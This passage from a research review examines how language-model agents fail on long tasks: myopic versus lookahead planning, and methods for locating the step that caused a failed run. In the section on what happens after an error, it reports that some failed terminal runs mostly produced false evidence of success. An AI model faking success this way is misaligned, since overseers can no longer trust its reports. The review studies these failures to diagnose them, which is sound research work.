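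FLARE had the highest average accuracy on all three question sets. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA beat a greedy GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the sixth. Plain lookahead accounts for roughly half of the improvement over greedy choice. The comparison between lookahead and greedy choice is also cleaner, because both agents use the same step scores and the lookahead agent only adds up more of them. FLARE also replaces summed step scores with a model's judgement of whole paths, so its further gain might not come from passing values backward.

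The researchers also read 50 failed runs for each method and question set. Under greedy choice and beam search, the most common failure was an early move that looked good but spoiled the rest of the run. Such moves were much rarer under FLARE, and agents more often looped or stopped too soon. This fits the claim that FLARE removes a particular kind of failure. It also fits the timing of errors on WebQSP, where questions need only one or two hops but FLARE's first error came at step 3.2 on average, after a good run should have ended.

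This planning uses many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With the small LLaMA model, FLARE used an average of about 21,000 tokens. Without the limit on proposed actions, it needed 61,000 to reach similar accuracy. *SAGE* (2026), a survey of game-playing agents built on language models, likewise reports that exploring possible futures makes their play more reliable but often takes extra search and computation.

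In *Beyond ReAct*, Wei, Dong and colleagues blame incremental decisions for the "local optimization traps" that catch tool-using agents, and propose planning first and executing afterwards. Wang and colleagues also see greedy choice as a problem, but disagree about how much an agent should settle at the start. They consider a complete advance plan brittle whenever the agent's judgement is imperfect, because an early misjudgement then carries through the entire run. A planner that looks far ahead may still make a large early commitment.

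### When the next-step score already contains the future

Contrary to the assumption so far, a local score can reflect distant consequences. A strong chess player may choose a move at a glance because they have learned from experience where such moves lead. If u(s, a) tracks the long-run value of an action, the greedy rule and the far-sighted rule choose the same action.

For language models, this possibility has a precise form. A model writes text one token at a time and scores each candidate for the next place. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that for any way of scoring complete texts there is an equivalent way of scoring single tokens, which produces every text with exactly the same probability. The token score q obeys

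q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

where s is the text so far, y is the next token and r is the immediate reward. V is the value of everything that could follow once y is in place, computed as the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over all possible next tokens. At the final token, nothing can follow and q equals r.

If the two actions in the example are tokens, each with a single possible continuation worth 0 after A and 10 after B, then q(A) = 5 + 0 = 5 and q(B) = 1 + 10 = 11. An agent that greedily picks the action with the highest q will now choose B without looking ahead, because q already includes the value of the continuation.

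The theorem guarantees that such a score exists, but training may not find it. Computing q exactly would require working backward from the end of every possible text, which is infeasible for long texts. Still, the theorem rules out the simplest version of the argument, that agents must be myopic because they produce their output one piece at a time. Whether they are myopic depends on the score that training produces.

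Some evidence suggests that training can replace much of the explicit search an agent would otherwise need to look ahead. Wang and colleagues tested agents on 200 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores where some sensible-looking actions lead to dead ends. FLARE, which uses explicit search, raised a ReAct agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts turn out, reached 77.4% without explicit search, a difference of less than one task out of the 200. The comparison is loose because the trained agent probably used a different underlying model.

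Older work on planning suggests the same. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, asking a model to reason in writing mainly made its plans more coherent from step to step. More of the plans could run, but few more were valid from start to finish. Reinforcement learning that rewarded long stretches matching a reference plan improved both results, especially on longer problems. This reward gave credit for partly correct plans, which is richer feedback than pass or fail.

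*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own written reasoning made it explore more and act more consistently on what it knew. But much of the paper uses "greedy" in a different sense, for an agent that settles on the option with the best payoffs so far and neglects the alternatives. One of the tasks was a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. No choice in a bandit problem closes off a later one, so an agent could stop being greedy in this sense and still ignore delayed consequences.

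### Do reasoning models use the futures they write down?

Current reasoning models write at length about what might happen before they answer. If they act on those passages, they are already doing a kind of lookahead, and results from 2024 models may no longer apply. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on these passages using four-in-a-row, a game in which players may place a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board. They chose it because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess or Go.

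Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 models and analyzed 9,696 passages of reasoning from the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis leaves out their closed models. GPT-5 converted each passage into a tree of the moves it discussed, including the player's candidate moves and the opponent's replies. The models' deepest lines averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves ahead. Earlier researchers estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, but they inferred this from the moves people played, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

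The researchers then tested which rule best predicted a model's final move. All the rules scored a board by its patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. One rule scored the boards at the ends of the tree and passed the values back, assuming each side would choose its best move. A myopic rule scored only the board right after each candidate move. The myopic rule predicted better for every model they could fit. When only one of these two rules predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the deeper rule 512 times. A third rule, with an adjustable weight on deeper positions, fitted best with that weight close to zero. Earlier research had found the reverse for human players.

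To test whether the models ignored their own lookahead, which a good prediction alone can't prove, Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting the concluding paragraphs and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered this by at most 2.1 percentage points. The written reasoning did affect the decision, but nearly all of the effect came from the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences.

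This is the best evidence that reasoning models still choose greedily, and it supports one of Wang and colleagues' main points, that simulating the future doesn't help unless the result can change the present choice. It is weaker evidence that the habit does harm. The myopic rule counts threats such as three in a row, which are valuable only because of the move that could come next, so the score already reflects some of the future. A paragraph in which the model discusses a move's immediate consequences might also include a conclusion it reached through deeper analysis elsewhere. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of candidates, those that looked further ahead did not.

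Much smaller models show a related pattern. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as they learned tic-tac-toe through reinforcement learning. They became much better players, but the study's analysis of their internal activity suggested that they had improved at exploiting what was already in the input, not at reasoning beyond it. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so players have little reason to learn long-range planning, and these models are tiny by current standards.

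Chen and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the myopia they found. The models may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. The myopia may also be sensible if a model's predictions of the board become less reliable with every imagined move, since relying on a distant position could then do more harm than ignoring it. The graph experiments largely avoid this problem because their simulations follow the true transition rule. An agent working on a large program, however, has to predict what its changes will do. If those predictions are wrong, searching deeper could make the agent more confident in the same bad commitment.

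## How researchers decide which step caused a failure

Researchers use several definitions of the step that caused a failure, and these can lead to different steps in the same run. Whether a failure counts as beginning early therefore depends on the definition used.

Suppose that on a Monday an agent has to order 40 chairs for an office, to arrive by Friday:

1. The agent opens supplier A's website. Nothing in the task favours A over supplier B, although B happens to deliver everything the next day.
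2. It searches for desks by mistake.
3. It notices and searches for chairs.
4. It chooses standard delivery, although the page states that standard takes a week and express takes two days.
5. It fills in the office address.
6. The last page shows a delivery date of next Monday. The agent places the order, which is final and uses up the budget.
7. It reports that the chairs will arrive by Friday.

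The first mistake is step 2, but it did no harm because the agent corrected it immediately.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the earliest root cause as the first step that introduces an error that matters to the failure and is still unrepaired at the end. By this definition, the earliest root cause is step 4. Step 6 doesn't qualify because it only carries out the choice made in step 4.

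Under another definition, a step caused the failure if correcting it would have saved the run. Steps 4 and 6 both qualify. *SIRCA* (2026) points out that a step's effect on the outcome often isn't enough to tell whether the error started there or was passed on from an earlier step. Researchers usually choose the earliest step that qualifies. But step 1 could also qualify, because someone who knew about supplier B's fast delivery could save the run by changing it, even though it was a reasonable choice on the evidence the agent had.

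Step 6 is the last point at which choosing again still helps, since the agent might notice the delivery date there and go back. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a closely related definition, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails, which also gives step 6. The method Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use in *AGENTRX* gives step 4. They look for the "first unrecoverable failure", which sounds like step 6, but their annotators work backward from the end to the earliest failure from which the agent *did not* recover.

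So the cause could be step 1, 2, 4 or 6 of a seven-step run, and a researcher could count the run as evidence for or against the early-commitment account without misreading it. Zhao and colleagues partly avoid this in their terminal runs by marking both the decisive error and lock-in.

### Labels from human readers

The Who&When dataset (2025) introduced this problem for groups of agents that take turns on a shared task. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams and 58 from hand-designed ones. For each run, expert readers named the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The readers judged this from the log alone, without correcting the step and rerunning the task.

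Readers who apply different definitions often choose different steps. When Barke and colleagues labelled 44 of the Who&When runs by their own rule, they marked the same step as the original readers in only 16.

People who use the same definition also disagree about which step caused a failure. LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. Its annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart, so they were disagreeing about more than exactly where an error began. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs it reviewed because of unresolved ambiguity or other problems with the labels.

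How well people agree on which step caused a failure depends on the kind of task. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three people label each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the labelers' agreement was 0.91 for runs in which an agent used tools while talking to a user and 0.67 for coding runs, which were about four times as long.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas about how to do the task. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled 289 runs, deliberately without guidance on what a good run looks like. They disagreed about which steps were harmful in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one reader may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts one that starts by writing code. In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several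 defensible causes, and they rank steps by how many experts blame them. Such runs fit poorly with the idea that one commitment decides the outcome, though disagreement among readers doesn't prove that a run had no turning point.

### Correcting a step and trying again

A more direct test is to correct the suspected step and see whether the agent then succeeds. AgentErrorBench provides suspected steps to test in 200 labelled failures from household tasks in a text game, general research questions and online shopping. *AgentDebug*, the paper that introduced it, describes a system that finds the root error and gives the agent corrective feedback for another attempt. The system raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 50%.

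The gain shows that the feedback is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the system found the cause, because an agent may do better with any sensible advice and a second chance. A control would give the same kind of advice at the wrong step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that a method called REFLECT includes wrong-step and placebo controls.

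A correct diagnosis can also fail this test. *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, separately counts reruns in which the agent fixes the original error but then makes a new critical one. If the chair-buying agent chose express delivery in the rerun but then typed the wrong address, the rerun would fail even though choosing standard delivery caused the first failure.

In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested how often changing one decision rescues a failed run. They asked two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to read a research agent's failed runs and pick the decision most worth changing. The model that picked the decision then wrote a replacement using only what the agent had known at that point, and the agent continued from there.

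| | Original decision | GPT-5's replacement | Gemini 2.5 Pro's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 failed text-search runs | 4% succeeded | 6% | 9% |
| 100 failed image-search runs | 11% succeeded | 17% | 23% |

If one bad decision usually settled the outcome and the stronger models could find it, these rescue rates should be much higher. But the models may have chosen the wrong decision or written a poor replacement. The agent also used image tools it had never trained with, so it may have lacked the skill to finish the task even after a bad decision was corrected.

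*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for the cause automatically. A model that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system reruns everything that follows. If the run still fails, the system restores the original step and tries the next one. It stops at the first correction that leads to success and labels the corrected step as the cause.

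This procedure can pick a step that comes before the real cause, because a rerun may succeed by luck. Suppose the real cause is step 8, and a rerun from any earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding whatever the correction. The search then has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9^7) of stopping before it reaches step 8. Testing each correction with several reruns would reduce this problem, but the published procedure uses one.

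Researchers can avoid having to search for the cause of a failure by creating the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* describes a set of 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then adding one error. The researchers know the cause of each failure, so the set is a good test of methods for finding it. It can't show when agents' own errors tend to occur, because the researchers chose where to add these errors.

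### Letting the agent choose again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step by having the same model choose again, without supplying a correction. The method keeps all actions before step k unchanged, reruns the agent from step k to the end, and repeats this K times. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so some reruns may end well. The effect of step k is the difference between the share of reruns that end badly and the result of the original run.

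Rerunning from a step can make an irrelevant step look important, because the agent also chooses again at every later step. Suppose a three-step run fails exactly when step 2 goes wrong, which happens 60% of the time, and the original run failed. If the agent restarts at step 3, every rerun fails, because the bad choice at step 2 is still there. If it restarts at step 1 or step 2, 60% of reruns fail, because either way it gets another try at step 2. Step 1 therefore appears to have as large an effect as step 2, even though it makes no difference to the outcome.

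Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the *latest* step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the example, this is step 2. Shah also tried the rule on a simulated three-step process whose middle step was designed to be decisive, and the rule picked that step.

The rule tends to pick the last missed chance, which may come long after the error began. In the chair run it could pick step 6, even though the trouble started at step 4. The result can also depend on the number of reruns. If the agent would notice the delivery date 10% of the time at step 6, there is a 35% chance that none of ten reruns succeeds, in which case the rule would pick an earlier step. With several hundred reruns it would almost certainly pick step 6. Step 6 may still be the most useful step for an overseer to know about, because it is the last one at which stopping the agent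 would have helped.

Some failures need two errors. Suppose a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. These figures match Shah's second simulation. If both original errors stay in place, the run always fails. If the agent chooses again at both steps, it fails 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The two errors together therefore raise the chance of failure by 91 percentage points.

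A's share of the failure depends on what happens at B. If B's error stays in place, choosing again at A cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, a difference of 0.70. The same is true of B, so the two effects add up to 1.40, which is more than the 0.91 drop from choosing again at both steps. If the agent also chooses again at B, A's error raises the failure rate only from 9% to 30%, a difference of 0.21. B's effect is the same size, so the two add up to 0.42, which is less than 0.91.

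The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages a step's effect over every order in which the original choices could be put back. For A this gives

(0.70 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455

and B gets the same, so the shares add up to 0.91. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step, with a total of 0.909 before rounding. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because a 20-step run has about a million combinations of steps to keep or redo, so the program samples some of the orders instead.

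The Shapley value suits cases that the early-commitment account explains poorly, such as a bad plan that does harm only because a later check misses it. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also allows for such cases, by defining the cause as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right result.

So far, Shah has checked the method only on these two simulated processes, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects. If the original run sent an email or deleted a file, going back to an earlier step also means undoing that action.

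Even in a closed test environment, restoring a saved state doesn't always reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states from an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored five copies of each, using a fixed program in place of the agent. The copies always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, the differences disappeared. None of the differences changed the final score, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would affect a real agent.

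Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish what the agent reads from the state of the world. In the website run, an experimenter could edit the log to show that the agent had entered the repository, but the agent would still be in the wrong folder. To test the effect of that error, the experimenter would have to change both the log and the folder the agent is in.

Few studies restore a working state partway through a run and continue with the same agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had language models classify 41 papers on agent failures in two separate passes. The models identified one such paper in one pass and three in the other.

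### How well automated methods find the labelled step

Most automated methods read the log of a failed run and pick a step as the cause. They do this after the run has ended, which is easier than catching a mistake as it happens. When Who&When appeared in 2025, the best method found the exact labelled step in about 14% of runs. Accuracy reported in 2026 is much higher on short runs but still low on long ones.

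*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods often choose a step that is too late. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's attempts to recover in the following steps also went wrong. Those attempts look worse in the log than the click does. The paper's method, SOAP, uses a language model's internal activity to score how unusual each step is. It then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps which that later step draws on.

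| Failed runs | Average steps | Exact step found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 9 | 48.4% | Qi and colleagues |
| | | 47.6% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| | | 46.0% | Rafi and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | 52 | 34.5% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| | | 29.1% | Rafi and colleagues |
| | | 22.4% | Qi and colleagues |
| AgentErrorBench, household tasks | 60 | 26.0% | Qi and colleagues |
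| Tool use with a simulated user (τ²-Bench) | 29 | 52.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) | 120 | 24.4% | Qi and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | 24.1% | Zhang and colleagues |

The methods use different underlying models, so small differences between their results mean little. Barke and colleagues tested their method on a separate set of 29 failed customer-service runs. A simple version found the step that caused the failure in 32.2% of them, compared with 17.2% for the best Who&When method. For their full system, they report a gain of 23.6 percentage points in locating failures.

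A good score on Who&When doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere. With the same underlying model, five existing methods found 30.4% to 36.4% of the labelled steps on Who&When but only 2.8% to 13.2% on LongRCA Bench. FALAT, the method from Rafi and colleagues, scored lowest on LongRCA Bench. The benchmarks differ in task as well as length, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. The 24.1% in the table comes from a new method that retrieves suspicious steps from the log and checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction.

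A random guess would pick the right step at least 11% of the time on the nine-step runs but only around 1% of the time on the coding runs, so 24.4% on the coding runs is much further above chance than it looks. People agreed on the exact step in only 40.3% of LongRCA pairs, so no method could be expected to match every label.

A method can also score well by exploiting patterns in the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing each method with rules that ignore the log and always pick the first, middle or last step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that every benchmark it examined had a similar weakness, which let a predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps. If a model has learned that causes tend to appear in a certain part of a run, its labels aren't independent evidence that they do.

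### How early would errors come by chance?

Even perfect labels would need a baseline, because first errors tend to fall in the first half of failed runs even when every step is equally risky, as the pⁿ model showed. If each of n steps has a chance q of a fatal error, the share of failed runs whose first fatal error has come by step k is

(1 − (1 − q)^k) / (1 − (1 − q)^n)

Setting this equal to one half gives the median. If F is the share of all runs that fail, the median falls at this fraction of the run:

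ln(1 − F/2) / ln(1 − F)

The fraction is always below one half, because (1 − F/2)² is larger than 1 − F. It depends only on the failure rate:

| Share of runs that fail | Half of first fatal errors come within |
|---|---|
| 10% | the first 49% of the run |
| 50% | the first 42% |
| 80% | the first 32% |
| 90% | the first 26% |
| 99% | the first 15% |

A weaker agent therefore seems likely to fail earlier than a stronger one on the same tasks, so a study should compare when each agent's errors occur with the timing its failure rate predicts, ideally task by task.

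The formula assumes that failed runs are as long as successful ones, but an agent in trouble may keep going until it reaches its step limit. If it makes a fatal error at step 20 of a job that should take 40 steps, then continues until step 100, the error appears to come 20% of the way through instead of halfway.

Labelling the earliest error as the cause also shifts labels toward the start of a run. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed runs and counted 381 errors, 50 of which were the labelled causes. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 205, 22 remained but had no effect, and 104 persisted to the end. That leaves about three errors per run, including the labelled cause, that might have mattered. If three errors fell at random points in a run, the earliest would come a quarter of the way through on average. Choosing the earliest makes sense if the other two followed from it, but if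 the three were independent, the rule makes randomly scattered errors look like an early cause.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, may have a similar effect. The LongRCA annotators read the whole run and knew that it had failed. A reader who knows that the chairs arrived late, and that supplier B would have delivered on time, may see the choice of supplier A as careless. One remedy is to show annotators each step without what came after it. Liu and colleagues applied this restriction to the model that wrote the replacement decision, but they gave the entire run to the model that chose which decision to replace.

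All these influences favour early labels, so they can't easily explain late ones. Qi and colleagues labelled 486 runs and often placed the critical error in the middle or later part. They attribute this to the tasks, in which agents question the user or explore the code before making the decisions that matter.

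## When decisive errors occur in coding and terminal runs

In command-line tasks, the labelled errors come much earlier. Zhao and colleagues, who annotated the website run, labelled 1,184 failed runs and placed half of the decisive errors at or before step 7. The median run was 27 steps long, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

### Three moments in a failed run

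The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model was run in three agent frameworks, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer. Zhao and colleagues kept 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for which they had runs from nearly all 21 combinations of model and framework. That left 1,794 runs, of which 610 succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people then checked the draft against the full record and settled every label. Their agreement on the timing was at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect. They may have agreed partly because they started from the same draft and neither overruled it. The annotators of LongRCA Bench, who had no draft labels to start from, agreed far less.

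| | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign of trouble, in runs that had one | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

An overseer's median fix window, from the decisive error to lock-in, was one step, even though the table's medians for those two events are five steps apart. The difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median difference. Suppose five runs have decisive errors at steps 3, 5, 7, 12 and 15, and lock in at steps 3, 12, 20, 12 and 16. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in is at step 12, but the windows are 0, 7, 13, 0 and 1 steps long, with a median of 1.

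The real recovery windows vary about as much as these. In 39% of the failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error. In 44%, the agent had at least three steps to recover, and in 20% it had more than ten. The table's four-step gap between lock-in and the first visible sign needs the same caution, since in some runs the sign came before lock-in.

### Is step 7 early?

If every step were equally risky, a 34% pass rate would put the median first fatal error at step 10 of 27, or 37% of the way through a run. The observed median is step 7, three steps earlier.

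Differences in difficulty between tasks could account for the gap. If half the tasks had a 5% pass rate and the other half a 63% pass rate, the average would still be 34%. But 72% of the failures would come from the hard half, where fatal errors arrive sooner, and the predicted median would fall to step 7. Real tasks vary this much in difficulty. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) sorted coding and terminal tasks into 340 categories and found that all five of their models could solve 66 of them, while none could solve another 65. Zhao and colleagues' study includes the same five models, and 71.4% of its data came from the CodeTracer collection.

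Wasted steps could also explain it, since most failed runs continue for some time after lock-in. If the job itself needed only 19 steps, the formula would again predict step 7.

These medians are therefore weak evidence that the opening steps are unusually dangerous. A better test would be to correct the decisive error and let the agent continue. If risk is constant, a run corrected at step 7 still has 20 risky steps left and would succeed about 45% of the time (0.34^(20/27)). If early commitments decide the outcome, the success rate should be well above that. Zhao and colleagues labelled existing runs and didn't perform this test.

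Li and colleagues varied how many steps an agent could take. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose from 12.7% with a limit of 10 steps to 38.0% with 40, but only to 41.7% with 100, and limits of 150 or more brought no further gain. They suggest that agents with a wrong early hypothesis spend the extra steps on redundant work. But success rates would also level off if the tasks these models could solve seldom took more than 40 steps, so the result doesn't establish that early errors cause the plateau.

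### What kind of error decided the runs

Zhao and colleagues also labelled the cause of each decisive error.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before a basic check | 3.7% |
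| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| Other | 0.6% |

The first five causes make up 57.9% of the total before rounding. Zhao and colleagues call them epistemic errors, in which the agent had the information it needed but misused it. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill. Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and framework, though their share ranged from 44% to 80%.

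This supports the early-commitment account better than the timing does. The most common cause was a false premise, a belief that later steps build on. Good strategies carried out badly, which come closest to Reason's slips, were much rarer. However, a false premise is hard to distinguish from a lack of knowledge. An agent that calls a function removed from the current version of a library has made an unverified assumption, but it also lacks knowledge of the library. The distinction matters to an overseer because a reminder to check assumptions helps only an agent that knows what to check.

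Wrong beliefs also arise later in a run. Li and colleagues found that environment problems and missing software dominated the early stages, while incorrect hypotheses and misplaced edits dominated the later stages, when the agent was changing and testing code.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives more weight to ability. Its review of 6,028 runs in which leading models failed hard tasks found that the most common failures were wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and regressions (new changes that break something which used to work), which it describes as a persistent "capability gap". Both results can be true, since a false premise may have led to the faulty algorithm in the finished work. Still, as models stop failing the easier tasks, lack of ability may well explain more of the failures that remain.

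### What happens after an error

After a run had locked in, the agent gave up within a few steps in only 18% of failed runs. In 24% it kept trying to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps, and these attempts used 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. In 28% it ran checks that could no longer change the result, and in 15% it repeated an approach that had already failed. In the remaining 15% it mostly produced false evidence of success.

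An agent that repairs the wrong problem has made a second commitment, this time to a diagnosis. It has noticed that something is wrong, and each repair might make sense if the diagnosis were right. An overseer who looked only at opening plans would miss the mistaken diagnosis.

In 71% of successful runs, or about 433, the agent recovered from at least one error. These made up roughly 27% of all runs that contained an error, so an early error is not enough to make a run fail. Annotators label decisive errors in hindsight, so a similar error in a successful run would count as one the agent had recovered from.

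Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. This comparison favours successful runs, because recovery never becomes impossible in them and the agent has until the end to respond. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, against 12 for failed ones. Part of that difference is automatic, because a successful repair ends once it works, while a failed one can continue until the agent runs out of steps.

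Whether a failed run can be rescued also depends on which agent tries. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on terminal tasks and saved the machine's state at the end of each failed run. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from that state. They told it that the earlier attempt had failed and gave it a general recovery procedure, but didn't show it the hidden tests. They collected about 10,000 successful recoveries that passed their quality checks, 88% of which took no more than 32 turns. Because they kept only successes, this count isn't a recovery rate, but it shows that thousands of runs were still repairable after the original agent had finished, at least by a stronger agent that had been told about the failure.

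### First mistakes and the errors that follow

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, by Rahman, Kim and colleagues, studied the first mistake instead of the decisive error. Its 2,518 runs consisted of 1,851 terminal tasks, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. The software repairs came from SWE-bench and related collections and required an agent to fix a reported fault in a real program.

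They took many of the terminal and software runs from the same CodeTracer collection, so their results don't independently confirm Zhao and colleagues'. Li and colleagues also chose long runs with clear chains of failure when they built a benchmark from that collection, which favours failures with an identifiable origin. This bias probably affects Zhao and colleagues' results less, because they used a nearly complete grid of tasks and systems.

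A language model sorted 6,967 mistakes by type and labeled each as either fresh (a root error) or a consequence of an earlier one (a cascade). The most common type was a high-level strategy that could not solve the task. This result gives only limited support to the claim that agents choose bad plans, because two models agreed poorly on the specific types, scoring 0.30 on the same scale. They agreed better on broad families of mistakes (0.66) and on whether a mistake was fresh (0.64).

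When mistakes are grouped into families, faulty actions such as invalid commands made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors together made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures usually begin with bad reasoning and planning, and that faulty actions are mostly a result of these earlier errors.

The root errors only partly support this. About 69% of reasoning errors were fresh, compared with 46% of planning errors and 35% of action errors. But action errors were so common that they still included about 1,100 fresh ones, compared with roughly 770 in planning and 520 in reasoning. An agent that never made a reasoning or planning error would still make many fresh action errors.

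After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs failed to solve the task. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its written reasoning. Agents that noticed an error usually did so because the environment had printed a message. Noticing made little difference to the outcome. In terminal tasks, 18% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 16% when it didn't. In software repair, both figures were 76%.

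### Failed runs with no marked mistake

The annotators found no first mistake in 588 of the failed runs, about 43%. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually, with no turning point. Such runs would fit the drift account, and they are too numerous to treat as exceptions.

However, under the labelling rules, a run has no first mistake only if every step in it is correct, so the labels for these runs contain no small errors that could have built up. The agent may have drifted without any single step looking wrong, but it may also have made reasonable choices that didn't work, or made an error that the annotators missed. These runs count against the claim that a visible early mistake explains most failures, but they are weaker evidence that drift explains them.

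The two main kinds of task also differ sharply in how much a marked mistake matters:

| | Software repair | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a marked mistake | 259 | 829 |
| Of these, solved the task | 72% | 19% |
| Runs with no marked mistake | 306 | 1,022 |
| Of these, solved the task | about 76% | about 50% |
| Share of failed runs with no marked mistake | 50% | 43% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the others. In software repair, 28% of the 259 runs with a marked mistake failed, or about 73 runs. These were half of all failures, so about 73 of the 306 runs without a marked mistake also failed.

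Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback agents receive. In software repair, a failing test can expose an error the agent missed, and a passing test can confirm the fix. Terminal tasks often lack such tests, so an agent may see that something is wrong without finding a way to correct it. Rahman and colleagues call this comparison directional because its samples are smaller. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since agents solved about 74% of the software repairs overall and 36% of the terminal tasks.

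In software repair, 72% of runs with a marked mistake succeeded, compared with about 76% of runs without one. Difficulty can't explain why the gap is so small. Either the tests caught nearly all the serious mistakes, or many of the marked steps did little harm in the first place.

First mistakes also came at different points in the two kinds of task, though their positions varied widely within each. In a selection of 541 terminal runs, the median first mistake came at step 7 and the median length was 24 steps, much like Zhao and colleagues' result. In 306 software repairs, the median first mistake came at step 14 of 23, which is past the middle, while the constant-rate formula always predicts a median in the first half.

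One reason may be that the labelling rule counts a decision as an error only if it changes something, so reading a file cannot be one. Agents that repair software usually begin by reading a lot of code. If an agent forms a wrong idea while reading, annotators may not mark an error until the agent writes the idea down or acts on it.

### Restarting the agent after each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured when failed runs lost their chance of success. They rebuilt the exact state of the computer after a given step and let the same agent continue from there many times, with the steps it had left. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at step t is then

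Δ_t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

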